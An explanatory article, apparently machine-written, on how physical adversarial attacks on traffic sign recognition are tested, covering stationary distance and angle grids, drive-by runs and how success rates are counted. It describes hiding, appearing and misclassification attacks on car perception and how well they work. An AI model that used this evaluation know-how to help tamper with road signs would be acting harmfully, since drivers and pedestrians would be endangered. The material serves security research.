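# How physical attacks on traffic signs are tested: distance and angle grids, drive-by runs and success rates

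## What is measured when an altered traffic sign is tested?

Traffic sign recognition is a driver-assistance function. A camera behind the windshield films the road, software finds the signs in the picture, and the car either shows them to the driver or acts on them itself. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States offer it.

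The software uses neural networks, programs that learn from labeled photographs what a sign looks like. Researchers have known since the mid-2010s that small, deliberate changes to a picture can make such a program give the wrong answer. On a road sign the change is physical, such as a few black and white stickers that look like graffiti, or a poster that covers the whole face of the sign. To test an alteration, researchers print it, put it up, photograph or film it, and count the failures. They then calculate an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the altered sign produced the failure the attacker wanted. The definition of a trial varies between papers, which causes much of the confusion over published rates.

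### From the camera to the brakes

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on self-driving software, built a pipeline to test what happens when a car approaches a stop sign at 25 mph (40 km/h). Twenty times a second, a neural network called a detector searches a whole camera frame and returns boxes, each with a label ("stop sign") and a confidence score. The software discards every box that scores below a cut-off of 0.3 or 0.4, depending on the detector. A tracker then links the boxes from successive frames into one record of one physical sign. It needs several detections to open that record and a long run of misses to delete it, so a single bad frame does not create or delete a record.

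Next the software estimates the distance to the sign, from a map or from the sign's size in the image. A planner compares that distance with the distance the car needs to stop. At the comfortable deceleration Shen and colleagues assumed, 3.4 m/s², a car at 25 mph needs about 18 m. If the tracker is still tracking the sign when the car is that far from it, the car starts to slow down.

Some tests use a simpler arrangement called crop-and-classify. A person or program crops the sign out of the frame, software resizes the crop to a fixed format, and a classifier picks one label from a closed list. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) used this method in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, cropping each picture by hand for a classifier that covered 17 American signs. The classifier could not overlook a sign, since a person had already found it. The results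 also depended on the crop. With careful manual crops, one set of stickers made the classifier label a stop sign "Speed Limit 45" in every photograph taken from fixed positions, but the average success rate fell to 70% when the crops were partly random.

A car on sale to the public often responds to a sign only by showing a symbol on the dashboard, and when the symbol appears depends on the type of sign. In the cars that Wang, Xie and colleagues tested, the symbol for a new speed limit appeared only when the car was halfway past the sign, whereas the symbol for a stop sign appeared beforehand and stayed on until the car had passed. Three of their four cars also kept a detected sign in memory until they passed its position, which the researchers call spatial memorization.

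Manufacturers keep most details of such systems secret, but what they do publish suggests that the systems combine neural networks with other methods. According to Bosch's *Operation principle of the multi purpose camera*, the company's front camera runs preprogrammed recognition, motion analysis and neural networks side by side. Bosch illustrates this with vehicles, curbs and road surfaces, so it is unclear how much of it applies to signs. Still, this mix of methods is a reason to be careful about applying a result from one academic detector to a car.

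### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

A hiding attack stops the system from detecting a real sign. An appearing attack is a printed pattern that makes the system report a sign that is not there. A misclassification attack makes the system read one sign as another. Shen and colleagues call these hiding, creation and alteration. What counts as a success depends on the kind of attack. If the system reports no stop sign in a frame, a hiding attack on a stop sign has succeeded in that frame, but an appearing attack meant to produce one has failed.

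A targeted attack succeeds only if the system gives the wrong label that the attacker chose in advance, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Eykholt and colleagues altered a Right Turn sign to make their classifier label it as Stop, and photographed it from 15 positions. The classifier labeled 11 of the photographs as Stop, a targeted success rate of 73.3%. It labeled the other four as Yield or Added Lane, which are also wrong, so the untargeted success rate for the same photographs is 100%.

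Tests also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box test, the attacker knows the model's internals and fits the pattern to them. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the pattern on one model and tests it on another whose internals they don't know. Every attack on a production car by an outsider is in practice a transfer attack, because carmakers do not publish their models.

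The gap between the two settings can be very large. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) pasted an older appearing attack into 1,000 digital street scenes. On YOLO v3, the detector used to build the attack and one of the widely used YOLO family, it produced a false stop sign in 98.6% of the scenes. On six of seven other detectors, it did so in less than 7%. Their own attack transferred far better, so the gap is not inevitable. Still, a success rate is hard to interpret unless the setting is reported with it.

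### How many pixels the sign gets

Distance enters every one of these tests, and the reason is simple geometry. A camera behaves roughly like a pinhole, and similar triangles give the width of an object in the image:

s = fL / D

Here s is the sign's width in pixels, f the camera's focal length in pixels, L the sign's real width and D its distance from the camera. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) applied the relation to a stop sign in the camera view of an approaching car.

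Data sheets often give a field of view instead of a focal length in pixels. The focal length is half the image width divided by the tangent of half the horizontal field of view, a conversion that *CoIn3D* (2026) sets out for several driving datasets. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), the paper behind the robotaxi company Waymo's public dataset, describes a front camera that produces images 1,920 pixels wide and covers 25.2° to either side, so f = 960 / tan 25.2°, or about 2,040 pixels. The table below applies the relation to a sign 75 cm wide, close to the 76 cm stop sign that Eykholt and colleagues used, and the last column applies it to a 10 cm sticker on that sign.

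| Distance | Width of the 75 cm sign | Width of a 10 cm sticker |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 38 pixels | 5 pixels |
| 20 m | 77 pixels | 10 pixels |
| 5 m | 306 pixels | 41 pixels |

Between 40 m and 5 m, the sign becomes eight times as wide in the image and covers 64 times as many pixels. A classifier may receive both cut-outs resized to the same dimensions, but the one from 40 m has been stretched from 38 pixels and contains no more detail than that. The car in the example above has to start braking at 18 m, where the sign is 85 pixels wide, so it has to identify the sign while it is smaller than that.

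These numbers apply to one camera and one sign. A variant of the formula in *On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection* (2025) assigns every pixel the same angle and gives a similar 41 pixels at 40 m. The size of the sign matters more than the choice of formula. That paper lists speed signs at 25 cm, and such a sign would span 13 pixels at 40 m. The camera matters as much as the size of the sign. In *Detection of the Group of Traffic Signs with Central Slice Theorem* (2019), signs about 25 m away measured 20 by 20 pixels, and some were so blurred that even people had trouble identifying them. With the Waymo camera, a 75 cm sign would not shrink to 20 pixels until it was about 77 m away. A test distance of 25 m therefore means little unless the report also gives the camera and the size of the sign.

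A detector can also miss an unaltered sign when the sign appears small in the image. Wang, Luo and colleagues filmed an unaltered stop sign with a phone and ran the video through YOLO v2, an older YOLO version. It detected the sign in every frame within 10 m, in 31% of frames between 15 and 20 m, and in none beyond 20 m. Missed frames at 30 m therefore don't show that a hiding attack on that detector worked, because it misses the unaltered sign at that distance too. A careful test includes a clean-sign baseline, which is the system's result on an unaltered sign under the same conditions.

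Distance can instead weaken appearing attacks, because the printed pattern has to remain effective despite the loss of detail. The attack by Ma and colleagues produced a false stop sign on YOLO v4 in 100% of frames within 10 m but in only 17% between 25 and 30 m. On Faster R-CNN, the rate stayed at 100% throughout, so the effect of distance depends heavily on the model.

### Standing still and driving past

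In a stationary test, researchers photograph the sign from chosen distances and angles, usually with an unaltered sign in the same positions for comparison. Eykholt and colleagues used this as the laboratory stage of their two-stage protocol. Because the positions are controlled, researchers can tell if an attack works head-on but fails at 30°. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) began by checking that all four of its models read every unaltered sign correctly from the positions used. The researchers then printed the altered signs on A4 paper, 21 cm wide. By the pinhole relation, a print that wide seen from 5 m covers about as many pixels as a 75 cm sign seen from 18 m, so the distances in such a test do not carry over directly to a road.

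In a drive-by test, a camera on a moving vehicle records the sign as the vehicle approaches and passes it. Researchers have less control over each picture, but the test includes motion, vibration and a continuous change in the sign's size. The frames are spread unevenly across those sizes. At 25 mph and 20 frames a second, the stretch from 40 m to 20 m yields about 36 frames and the stretch from 20 m to 5 m about 27, so more than half of the frames show the sign at less than 77 pixels. Starting the recording farther back increases the share of tiny signs. A plain average over all frames therefore depends on the starting distance but doesn't show it.

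### Frames, tracks and drives

The smallest unit scored is a single picture. A per-frame rate counts each video frame or photograph as one trial. It is the most common figure in the literature and is easy to collect, since one approach to the sign produces dozens of trials. But neighboring frames are nearly identical, so the trials are not independent, and a car does not brake on the basis of a single frame.

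The next larger unit is the track, which consists of all the frames in which a vehicle sees one physical sign during one approach. A per-track rate counts each approach as one trial, so it needs a rule for combining the results from many frames. Eykholt and colleagues expected a vehicle to classify frames at regular intervals and take a majority vote. Under that rule, an attack succeeds if 85% of the frames in an approach are misread and fails if 45% are.

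Finally, a test can treat each run past the sign as one trial and score it by what the vehicle did, either whether the dashboard showed the sign or whether the car crossed the stop line. Testers don't need to see inside the software, so a run is the natural unit for testing production cars. This method is slow, and the number of trials tends to be small.

The three units can give very different results for the same attack. Wang, Luo and colleagues reproduced earlier hiding attacks on stop signs, the best of which succeeded in 71.2% of frames. They then fed the measured detection rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and brakes. In ten runs at each speed they tried, the car never crossed the stop line.

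The difference can also run the other way. Ma and colleagues report 83.3% for their appearing attack when the trial is a video frame, and 97% when it is a drive past one of two production cars, with ten runs per scenario and an experimenter in the back seat reading the display. (The frames went through research detectors and the drives through the carmakers' own systems, so more than the unit changed.)

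Wang, Xie and colleagues show why a per-frame average cannot determine whether an attack succeeds over a whole drive. In their example, an attack fails in every frame over one half of the approach and works in every frame over the other half, so its per-frame success rate is 50%. If the car has spatial memorization, a hiding attack with this record succeeds in 0% of drives, because the car detects the real sign during the half where the attack fails and remembers it. An appearing attack with the same record succeeds in 100% of drives, because the car detects the false sign during the half where the attack works and remembers it.

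The best-known figure in this field is the 84.8% success rate that Eykholt and colleagues reported for stickers on a stop sign in a drive-by test. They took every tenth frame of video from a phone on a car moving at 20 mph or less and cropped the sign out of each one. A frame counted as a success only if a classifier whose internals they knew labeled the sign "Speed Limit 45". The figure is a valid measure of how often that happened, but it does not mean that 85% of cars would run the sign or that the stickers would work on 85% of approaches. A reported success rate is clear only if the paper states what it counted as a trial and as a success.

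## How does a stationary test over distances and angles work?

Researchers choose the camera positions for a stationary test in advance, so the success rate depends on those positions as well as on the stickers. Eykholt and colleagues published a protocol for such tests in 2017 because they had found no standard way to evaluate physical attacks. They reasoned that as a car approaches a sign, distance and viewing angle change faster than anything else from one camera picture to the next. An attack that works from one spot may fail a few meters away, so they tested from a set of spots.

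### Fifteen positions, two photographs each

The viewing angle is the angle between the direction a sign faces and the line from the sign to the camera. At 0° the camera is directly in front of the sign. At 60° the sign looks half as wide, because its apparent width is proportional to the cosine of the angle.

Eykholt and colleagues placed the camera at 15 of the 35 possible combinations of seven distances and five angles. At 5 ft (1.5 m) from the sign, they used 0° (head-on), 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°; at 10 ft, 0°, 15° and 30°; at 15 and 20 ft, 0° and 15°; and at 25, 30 and 40 ft (12.2 m), only 0°. Seven of the 15 positions are head-on, and five are only 1.5 m from the sign.

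At each position they photographed an unaltered sign and an altered one, keeping the camera at about the same height. They cropped the sign out of both pictures and gave the crops to a classifier. They didn't control the light, which ranged from indoor to outdoor, so the two pictures in a pair may have been lit differently.

### Which photographs count

The attack success rate is then a fraction:

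success rate = Σ 1{f(A(c)) = y\* and f(c) = y} / Σ 1{f(c) = y}

c is the photograph of the clean sign from one position, A(c) is the photograph of the altered sign from the same position, and f is the classifier's label for a photograph. The true label is y and the attacker's chosen label is y\*. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and both sums run over all positions. For an untargeted attack, any label other than y satisfies the first condition.

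A position counts only if the classifier read the clean sign correctly from there. Suppose it does so at 12 of the 15 positions, and the altered sign produces the attacker's label at 9 of those 12 and at 1 of the other 3. The success rate is then 9/12, or 75%, whereas counting all positions would give 10/15, or 67%. The tenth misreading is excluded because the classifier also misread the clean sign from that position, so the error can't be attributed to the stickers.

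The rate then covers only 12 of the 15 positions. If the classifier misreads the clean sign mostly at long range, the formula in effect turns a test out to 12 m into a test out to 8 m. This problem didn't arise with Eykholt and colleagues' main classifier, which read the clean signs correctly under every test condition.

### The results, counted again

The researchers tested five combinations of alteration and classifier. Besides the classifier for American signs, they used one trained on German signs, with American stop signs in place of the German ones. They published the label for every position, so anyone can redo the count.

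| Alteration and classifier | Targeted successes, all 15 positions | At 5 ft (5 positions) | Farther away (10 positions) | Any wrong label, all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed stop sign with faint changes, American-sign classifier | 15 (100%) | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Printed Right Turn sign with altered arrow, American-sign classifier | 11 (73.3%) | 3 | 8 | 15 |
| Graffiti-style stickers on a stop sign, American-sign classifier | 10 (66.7%) | 1 | 9 | 11 |
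| Abstract stickers on a stop sign, American-sign classifier | 15 (100%) | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Abstract stickers on a stop sign, German-sign classifier | 12 (80%) | 4 | 8 | 13 |

The counts match the published percentages and show how much a percentage can depend on the choice of positions. The graffiti-style stickers failed at five positions, four of them at 5 ft, where the classifier output "Stop" three times and "Yield" once. Without the 5 ft positions, their success rate rises from 66.7% to 90%. Eykholt and colleagues suspected that a mismatch in the sticker regions was one reason for the weaker 66.7% result. The abstract stickers on the German-sign classifier succeeded at 80% of both the 5 ft positions and the farther ones, so leaving out the 5 ft positions doesn't change their rate.

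Whether to keep the 5 ft positions in the grid should depend on whether a car's camera would ever capture a sign from there, not on whether dropping them improves the result.

The definition of success matters about as much. If any wrong label counts, rather than only the attacker's target label, successes on the Right Turn sign rise from 11 to 15. Successes for the graffiti-style stickers rise only from 10 to 11, because the classifier still read the sign correctly in four of their five failures. A wide gap between the targeted and untargeted rates means that the attack reliably prevents the correct label but can't reliably produce the target label.

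The formula uses only the label to which the classifier gives the highest confidence, so a success can be narrow. Over the 15 photographs of the printed stop sign, the average confidence in "Speed Limit 45" was about 81%. Over the 11 successes with the Right Turn sign, the average confidence in "Stop" was about 32%. One of those 11, taken at 5 ft and 30°, counts as a full success even though "Stop" and "Yield" tied at 13% to the nearest percent. A slightly different photograph of the same sign might well have failed.

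### Who draws the crop

Cropping a photo differently gives the classifier a slightly different picture. Eykholt and colleagues cropped photos by hand so that each altered sign would sit in the frame as the clean signs had when they computed the stickers. They also tried partly random crops, which guaranteed only that most of the sign stayed in the picture. With these crops, the abstract stickers' targeted success rate fell from 100% to 70% on the American-sign classifier and from 80% to 60% on the German-sign classifier.

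With random crops, the untargeted success rate, which counts any wrong label, was 90% on the American-sign classifier and 100% on the German-sign one. With hand crops, by the count above, it was 100% and 87%. On the German-sign classifier, the rougher crops therefore made both the attacker's label and the correct label less common.

A bad crop may also cause the classifier to misread a clean sign. The researchers report the random-crop rates without clean-sign results for the same crops, so readers can't separate the effect of the stickers from the effect of the cropping. Their formula would account for this if they applied it to each crop.

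In a vehicle, a detector draws the box around the sign, and the box shifts a little from frame to frame, so the 100% success rate on hand-cropped images is a favorable case for the attacker. Any test of a classifier on photographs has this problem, but tests of detectors, which many later grids use, do not.

### What a car on a straight road sees

Suppose a sign stands 3 m to the side of the camera's path on a straight road and squarely faces the oncoming traffic. When the car still has a distance D to travel before it draws level with the sign, the viewing angle is

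θ = arctan(3 / D)

This gives angles of 4° at 40 m, 9° at 20 m, 15° at about 11 m, 30° at about 5 m and 45° at 3 m. The camera faces the sign nearly head-on for most of the approach. The angle exceeds 30° only in about the last 5 m, which a car at 25 mph (40 km/h) covers in less than half a second.

We can use the same geometry to check the 15 positions against the road. I assume the distances in the grid are straight lines from the camera to the sign, so the sine replaces the tangent.

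| Distance from camera to sign | Angles in the 15-position grid | Angle from a lane 3 m to the side |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ft (1.5 m) | 0°, 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° | never this close |
| 10 ft (3.0 m) | 0°, 15°, 30° | 80° |
| 15 ft (4.6 m) | 0°, 15° | 41° |
| 20 ft (6.1 m) | 0°, 15° | 29° |
| 25 ft (7.6 m) | 0° | 23° |
| 30 ft (9.1 m) | 0° | 19° |
| 40 ft (12.2 m) | 0° | 14° |

None of the 15 positions lies on this car's path. A car that passes 3 m from a sign never comes within 1.5 m of it, so it is fair to discount the five nearest photographs, which include four of the graffiti stickers' five failures. A narrow camera would also miss the sign at wide angles. The Waymo front camera from the previous section covers 25.2° to either side, so on this road the sign would leave its picture about 6.4 m before the car drew level with it.

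Between 25 and 40 ft the grid contains only head-on photographs, while the car would see the sign at 14° to 23°. This probably makes little difference for most of the alterations, but it might for the abstract stickers on the German-sign classifier. They succeeded in all seven head-on photographs but in only two of the four taken at 15°, so the far positions raise their average. One photograph per position is too few to be sure that the angle matters, especially as the stickers succeeded at 15° from 20 ft with 97% confidence.

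The grid also ends at 12.2 m, but the car in the earlier braking example had to start slowing at about 18 m. A planner would therefore have decided whether to brake before the car reached the farthest position in the grid.

Eykholt and colleagues note that the viewing angle normally changes when a car turns, changes lanes or follows a curve. On a bend with a radius of 50 m, the curvature alone puts a sign 30 m ahead along the road at a viewing angle of about 17°. For the angle to reach 45° at that distance, the road would have to turn 90° within the 30 m. Moderate angles at long range are therefore common on curves, while extreme angles occur at junctions and sharp bends.

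### From points to regions

*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022) tested regions instead of single positions. The researchers divided the distance into five stretches (0–10, 10–15, 15–20, 20–25 and 25–30 m) and the angle into five sectors (−60° to −45°, −45° to −30°, −30° to 30°, 30° to 45° and 45° to 60°), which gave 25 cells. In each cell they filmed the sign from far to near at a constant speed and ran more than 200 frames through a detector, where the older protocol used one photograph. Because the camera moves, this is not strictly a stationary test, but the researchers still fix the viewing conditions and fill in a table.

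They tested a 40 km/h speed limit sign with the same material and size as real signs. They tried to make the detector miss it, classify it as a 60 km/h sign, or classify it as anything other than a 40 km/h sign. They also made a printed panel meant to be detected as a 5 km/h sign.

For misclassification attacks, Jia and colleagues count only frames in which the detector read the clean sign correctly, as Eykholt and colleagues did. For the hiding attack, a success still requires that the detector finds the clean sign and misses the altered one, but the denominator includes every frame. Suppose a cell has 200 frames, and the detector finds the clean sign in 150 of them and misses the altered sign in 120 of those 150. Eykholt and colleagues' formula gives 120/150, or 80%, while the hiding formula gives 120/200, or 60%. The hiding formula is more cautious because frames in which the detector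 misses the clean sign can only lower the rate, but its result depends on how well the detector finds clean signs as well as on the strength of the attack.

The table of cells shows the distances and angles at which each attack fails. In daylight, the appearing attack did well between 10 and 15 m and almost failed beyond 25 m. The targeted misclassification worked best between 10 and 20 m at angles up to 45°, and wide angles reduced its success most when the camera was very near or very far. Angle had no regular effect on the untargeted version. The researchers repeated the grid in cloudy weather and at night. Detection of the clean sign also dropped sharply beyond 25 m, which they attributed to camera resolution, so some of the attacks' weakness at that range comes from the camera.

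They then raised the sign from 1.5 m to 5.5 m above the ground and filmed it head-on again. Between 25 and 30 m, the success rate of the targeted misclassification rose from 3% to 57%. Between 0 and 10 m, it dropped by 45%, while that of the appearing attack rose from 60% to 100%. A camera 1.5 m above the ground would see the raised sign, 4 m higher, from 22° below at 10 m but from only about 8° below at 28 m. This vertical angle may explain the changes at close range, but it is a poor explanation for the jump at 25 to 30 m. The different background behind a high sign could matter as much there, and the experiment did not vary angle and background separately.

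On the straight road above, the viewing angle stays below 30° until the car is about 5 m from the sign, so nearly the whole approach falls within the grid's middle sector. The other 20 cells cover curves, junctions and the last few meters. An average over all 25 cells would therefore give four-fifths of its weight to views that are rare in ordinary driving. Jia and colleagues also limited their later road test to angles from −30° to 30°.

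### The objection to turning the sign

Wang, Luo and colleagues objected that earlier researchers had collected frames by moving straight toward the stop sign and had imitated other viewing angles by rotating the sign. Stop signs stand at the roadside, so cars don't drive straight at them.

Rotating a sign by 30° produces the same outline in the picture as moving the camera 30° to the side, but the rest of the scene differs. Sunlight strikes a rotated sign differently, and a sign that the camera approaches directly stays in the middle of the frame, whereas a roadside sign drifts toward the edge. The more serious problem is that the angle stays fixed as the camera approaches, at 0° if it drives straight at the sign and at 45° if the sign is rotated by 45°. On a straight road, the angle to a roadside sign changes as the car gets closer.

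To fix this, they put a stop sign at the roadside and recorded it with a phone along the driving direction, from 45 m down to 4 m, so the angle changed only with distance. They chose 45 m because it exceeded the range of all earlier tests of this kind and matches the braking distance at more than 50 mph, which is faster than cars usually go where there are stop signs. They split the range into eight 5 m pieces and a 1 m piece nearest the sign, and based each detection rate on at least 400 frames. With a sign 3 m to the side, the angle would stay below 17° through the first seven pieces and reach 37° at the end.

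The resulting table has one row for distance, which is simpler to read than 25 cells and closer to how a car really approaches a sign. It doesn't cover curves, so testing a sign at a bend still requires the wide-angle cells.

### Grids in 2025 and 2026

Recent grids vary widely in range. At the short end, *The Outline of Deception* uses photographs of altered signs taken from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m, at 0° and 15° to either side. The success rate was 78.3% on the classifier whose internals were known. It hardly changed with angle but fell with distance, which the paper attributes partly to the small A4 prints. Those distances correspond to roughly 2 to 5 m for a sign 75 cm wide.

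*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a defense on a real Speed Limit 35 sign with printed bars attached, photographed from 76, 203, 292 and 458 cm. Four standard classifiers mislabeled the sign in 10 of 16 cases, compared with 4 of 16 after training with the paper's method. The 16 cases come from four photographs, each given to four models, so they are far from 16 independent trials. Even the longest distance is short, since a car 458 cm from the sign on the road in the example above is about 3.5 m from passing it.

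Ma and colleagues filmed their appearing attack from distances of up to 30 m, moving from far to near at several angles and in three levels of light. Their camera was configured like those in Baidu's Apollo self-driving system. They did not compare their per-frame rate with one for a clean sign, which is defensible for an appearing attack because there is no real sign to misread. The corresponding check would be to film a harmless poster in the same spot and count any false stop signs.

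The head-on results in 5 m steps show that an attack's success rate does not always fall steadily with distance. YOLO v11 detected the false stop sign in every frame up to 10 m, in 41% of frames between 20 and 25 m, and in 62% between 25 and 30 m. Faster R-CNN detected a false speed limit sign in only 53% of frames within 5 m but in 100% from 5 to 15 m, so a test limited to 5 to 15 m would have missed the weakness at close range.

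*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticizes physical testing as often unsystematic, with isolated successes and frame counts that don't allow a fair comparison between attacks. It proposes a controlled grid from 2 to 9 m, with angles up to 45° to either side and up to 20° above and below. The vertical angles are useful because a change of height affected the results of Jia and colleagues. The grid's short range limits how well its results apply to cars.

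*AngleRoCL* (2025) uses a much finer angle grid, with one-degree steps from −90° to 90°, for five detectors in six environments. This was practical only because the researchers pasted the patches digitally into photographs from car-mounted cameras. They also ran physical tests but noted that these cost more and are more complex. If an average over the grid counts every degree equally, a third of the weight falls on angles beyond 60°, where a flat sign appears less than half as wide as it does head-on and a driver on a straight road has almost passed it.

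### What a grid is good for

The main strength of a stationary test is that a researcher can change one thing and keep the rest the same. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), researchers placed a spinning infrared display, which affects only cameras without an infrared filter, in front of real signs and filmed 30-second clips from 5, 10, 15 and 20 m. They repeated the measurements with the display still spinning but its lights off. In the main tests, both classifiers then read every frame correctly, so the misreadings with the lights on came from the light and not from the display partly covering the sign. When the researchers tried other models, a few combinations of model and distance failed this control. One classifier misread the stop sign at 15 and 20 m even with the lights off, so a high success rate for that classifier at those distances is weak evidence about the attack.

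Sticker tests could borrow this idea by also testing plain stickers of the same size and in the same position as the attack stickers. A clean sign controls for distance, angle and light, but not for the effect of covering part of the sign.

*AdvScene* (2026), which tests printed patches in rendered scenes, handles the same problem differently. It reports results separately for each group of viewing conditions, and next to the raw success rate it gives an "attack gain", the failure that the patch causes beyond what the clean object already shows. Unlike the older formula, which removes the positions where the clean sign fails, the attack gain keeps them and corrects for them, so the range under test doesn't shrink.

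Fixed positions also make a test repeatable. Wang, Luo and colleagues rebuilt an older hiding attack with a reported success rate of about 63.5% between 0 and 30 ft. Outdoors, with the same set-up, they measured 61.0%. The two teams used different prints and cameras, and they could compare their results only because the older paper had stated its range.

Another attack that Wang, Luo and colleagues tested, on Faster R-CNN, mostly failed. It hid the stop sign in about 47% of frames between 40 and 45 m and in none nearer than that. Its average of 5.2% doesn't show that it worked only at a distance where a car at city speeds still has plenty of time to see the sign.

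How well a grid locates such failures depends on its spacing. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* reports that a 15 cm version of the infrared display, showing a pattern of two sectors, fooled one classifier in 0% of frames at 5 m, 88% at 10 m, 1% at 15 m and 4% at 20 m. The attack would have looked strong if tested only at 10 m and useless if tested only at 5, 15 and 20 m. The four results also leave the success rates at 8 m and 12 m unknown, although a car passes through both distances.

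## How does a drive-by test work?

In the second stage of their protocol, Eykholt and colleagues filmed the whole approach to the sign from a moving car, including the stretches between the grid positions.

### The procedure of 2017

A phone mounted on the car starts recording about 250 ft (76 m) from the sign. The driver approaches on a straight road at normal speed, between 0 and 20 mph (32 km/h) in these tests, and the recording stops once the car has passed the sign. The researchers film an unaltered sign and an altered one in separate runs. They crop the sign by hand from every tenth frame and give the crop to the classifier. They calculate the success rate much as in the stationary test, using frames instead of photographs.

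They skipped frames because a vehicle probably can't classify every one. They also tried every fifteenth frame and saw no significant change in the success rates. At a steady 20 mph and 30 frames a second, a common phone setting, the approach lasts 8.5 seconds and yields about 26 scored frames, 3 m apart.

The formula from the stationary test is harder to apply to video. It compares each photograph of the altered sign with one of the clean sign taken from the same position, but two drives never match frame for frame because the car's timing and speed vary. In this test, the American-sign classifier read the clean sign correctly in every sampled frame of two consecutive videos, so every frame of the altered sign counted despite the mismatch. If the software misreads the clean sign in some frames, testers have to match frames by distance, which a phone video doesn't record.

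The American-sign classifier labeled the printed stop sign with faint changes "Speed Limit 45" in 100% of the sampled frames, and the stop sign with abstract stickers in 84.8%. The German-sign classifier labeled the stop sign with abstract stickers "Speed Limit 80" in 87.5% of the frames from two consecutive videos. The samples may be small, since 84.8% could come from as few as 33 frames (28 out of 33) and 87.5% from as few as eight. If the 84.8% did come from 33 frames, each frame counted for about 3 percentage points.

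The abstract stickers fooled the American-sign classifier less often on the road than in the laboratory (84.8% against 100%) and the German-sign classifier more often (87.5% against 80%). The improvement is probably due to viewing angle. In the grid, the stickers failed on the German-sign classifier only at 15° and 45°, and a camera in a car on a straight road views a sign nearly head-on until the car is close. The drop on the American-sign classifier may come from distance, since the drive started 76 m away, six times the farthest grid distance. At 76 m, a stop sign would be about 20 pixels wide in the Waymo camera described earlier. A single success rate for the whole approach isn't enough to confirm that distance caused the drop.

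Eykholt and colleagues ran drive-by tests on the American-sign classifier with only the two alterations that had scored 100% in the lab tests. They give no drive-by results for the graffiti-style stickers or the Right Turn sign, which had scored lower, so the published drive-by rates describe the strongest alterations.

The driver's speed also affects the success rate, because a camera takes frames at equal intervals of time, not distance. Suppose a car covers the first 60 m at 20 mph and the last 16 m at 5 mph. The first part takes 6.7 seconds and the second 7.2, so more than half of the frames come from the last fifth of the road. Slowing down as if to stop at the sign therefore gives the near views much more weight than driving past at a steady speed.

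### Classifiers and detectors

*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) reports an early drive-by test of a detector. Researchers altered 30 cropped photographs of stop signs with three methods and printed the results. They then simulated a car driving past the prints, and YOLO still detected a stop sign in most frames. The researchers also attacked a classifier as a control. The test showed that a pattern can fool the software in one picture but fail over most of an approach.

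Eykholt and colleagues replied that they had attacked classifiers, and that detectors were outside the scope of their paper. The researchers behind the simulated drive agreed that classifiers and detectors are different targets. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports their finding that the stop signs that had fooled the classifier did not fool two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Unlike a classifier, a detector has to locate the sign itself, and the box it draws around the sign is imprecise. A pattern therefore has to keep working as the box shifts, as well as when size, angle and light change.

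The next year, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues did fool detectors on video (*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, 2018). A printed poster over the stop sign hid it from YOLO v2 in 85.6% of frames in the laboratory and 72.5% outdoors. Stickers hid it in 85% of frames in the laboratory and 63.5% outdoors. The poster also hid the sign from Faster R-CNN, which the researchers had not used to make it, in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors. The tests reached only 30 ft (9 m), half the distance that a car at 25 mph needs to brake, and the researchers named moving vehicles as an open question.

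The result of a hiding attack also depends on the detector's confidence cut-off. Eykholt and colleagues set it to 0.1 for YOLO v2, below the default of 0.25. Jia and colleagues used 0.25, and a 2026 test described below used 0.3. If the detector still gives an altered sign a score of 0.2, the attack fails with a cut-off of 0.1 but succeeds with 0.25 or 0.3.

### Automatic detection and a different denominator

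*DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) replaced the hand cropping with software. A GoPro camera behind a car's windshield filmed at 30 frames a second as the car approached a printed sign from about 25 m away at about 16 km/h. Each sign was 30 inches (76 cm) across and hung 2 m above the ground on a pole to the left of the road. A program searched every fifth frame for circles, cropped what it found and passed the crop to a classifier. The approach would last about 5.6 seconds and give about 34 scored frames, roughly 0.74 m apart.

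They defined the success rate as

drive-by success = frames in which the software detects a sign and gives it the attacker's label / frames in which the software detects a sign

Suppose the software detects a sign in 20 of the 34 scored frames and gives the attacker's label in 18 of those 20. The rate is 18/20, or 90%, although the attack worked in only 53% of the scored frames. The gap matters less when someone alters a real speed limit sign to read as another, because the car still misses the true limit in a frame with no detection. But Sitawarin and colleagues also altered company logos and blank discs so that the software would read them as traffic signs. In these appearing attacks, a frame with no detection is a failure, and the formula leaves it out.

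The published rates were 92.8% for altered traffic signs, 96.5% for the discs and 52.5% for the logos, each averaged over two signs with three runs per sign. The researchers made 760 altered images on a computer and chose six for the road test, all of which had done well in simulation. Because of this selection, the rates don't describe a typical altered image, though an attacker would choose images in the same way.

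They then ran the same videos through a second classifier, which they had not used to make the signs. The altered traffic signs scored 96.7% and the discs 97.7%, slightly more than on the first classifier. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that the figures for the second classifier cover only the better sign of each pair, while those for the first average both, so the increase doesn't mean that the attacks grew stronger in transfer. Even counting only the better sign of each pair, the logos scored 32.7%.

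### Phones, faster cars and recent runs

The tests in *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) are partway between a grid test and a drive-by test. Researchers filmed the sign with two phones, moving them through 5 m stretches at fixed angles to it, and counted every frame, including any in which the detector would have missed a clean sign. At distances of 5 to 25 m, their hiding attack on YOLO v3 succeeded in 60% of frames head-on and 83% at 60°. In a separate check, the detector found an unaltered sign about as well at wide angles as head-on, so the higher figure is mostly due to the attack. The head-on figure is more relevant to a drive on a straight road.

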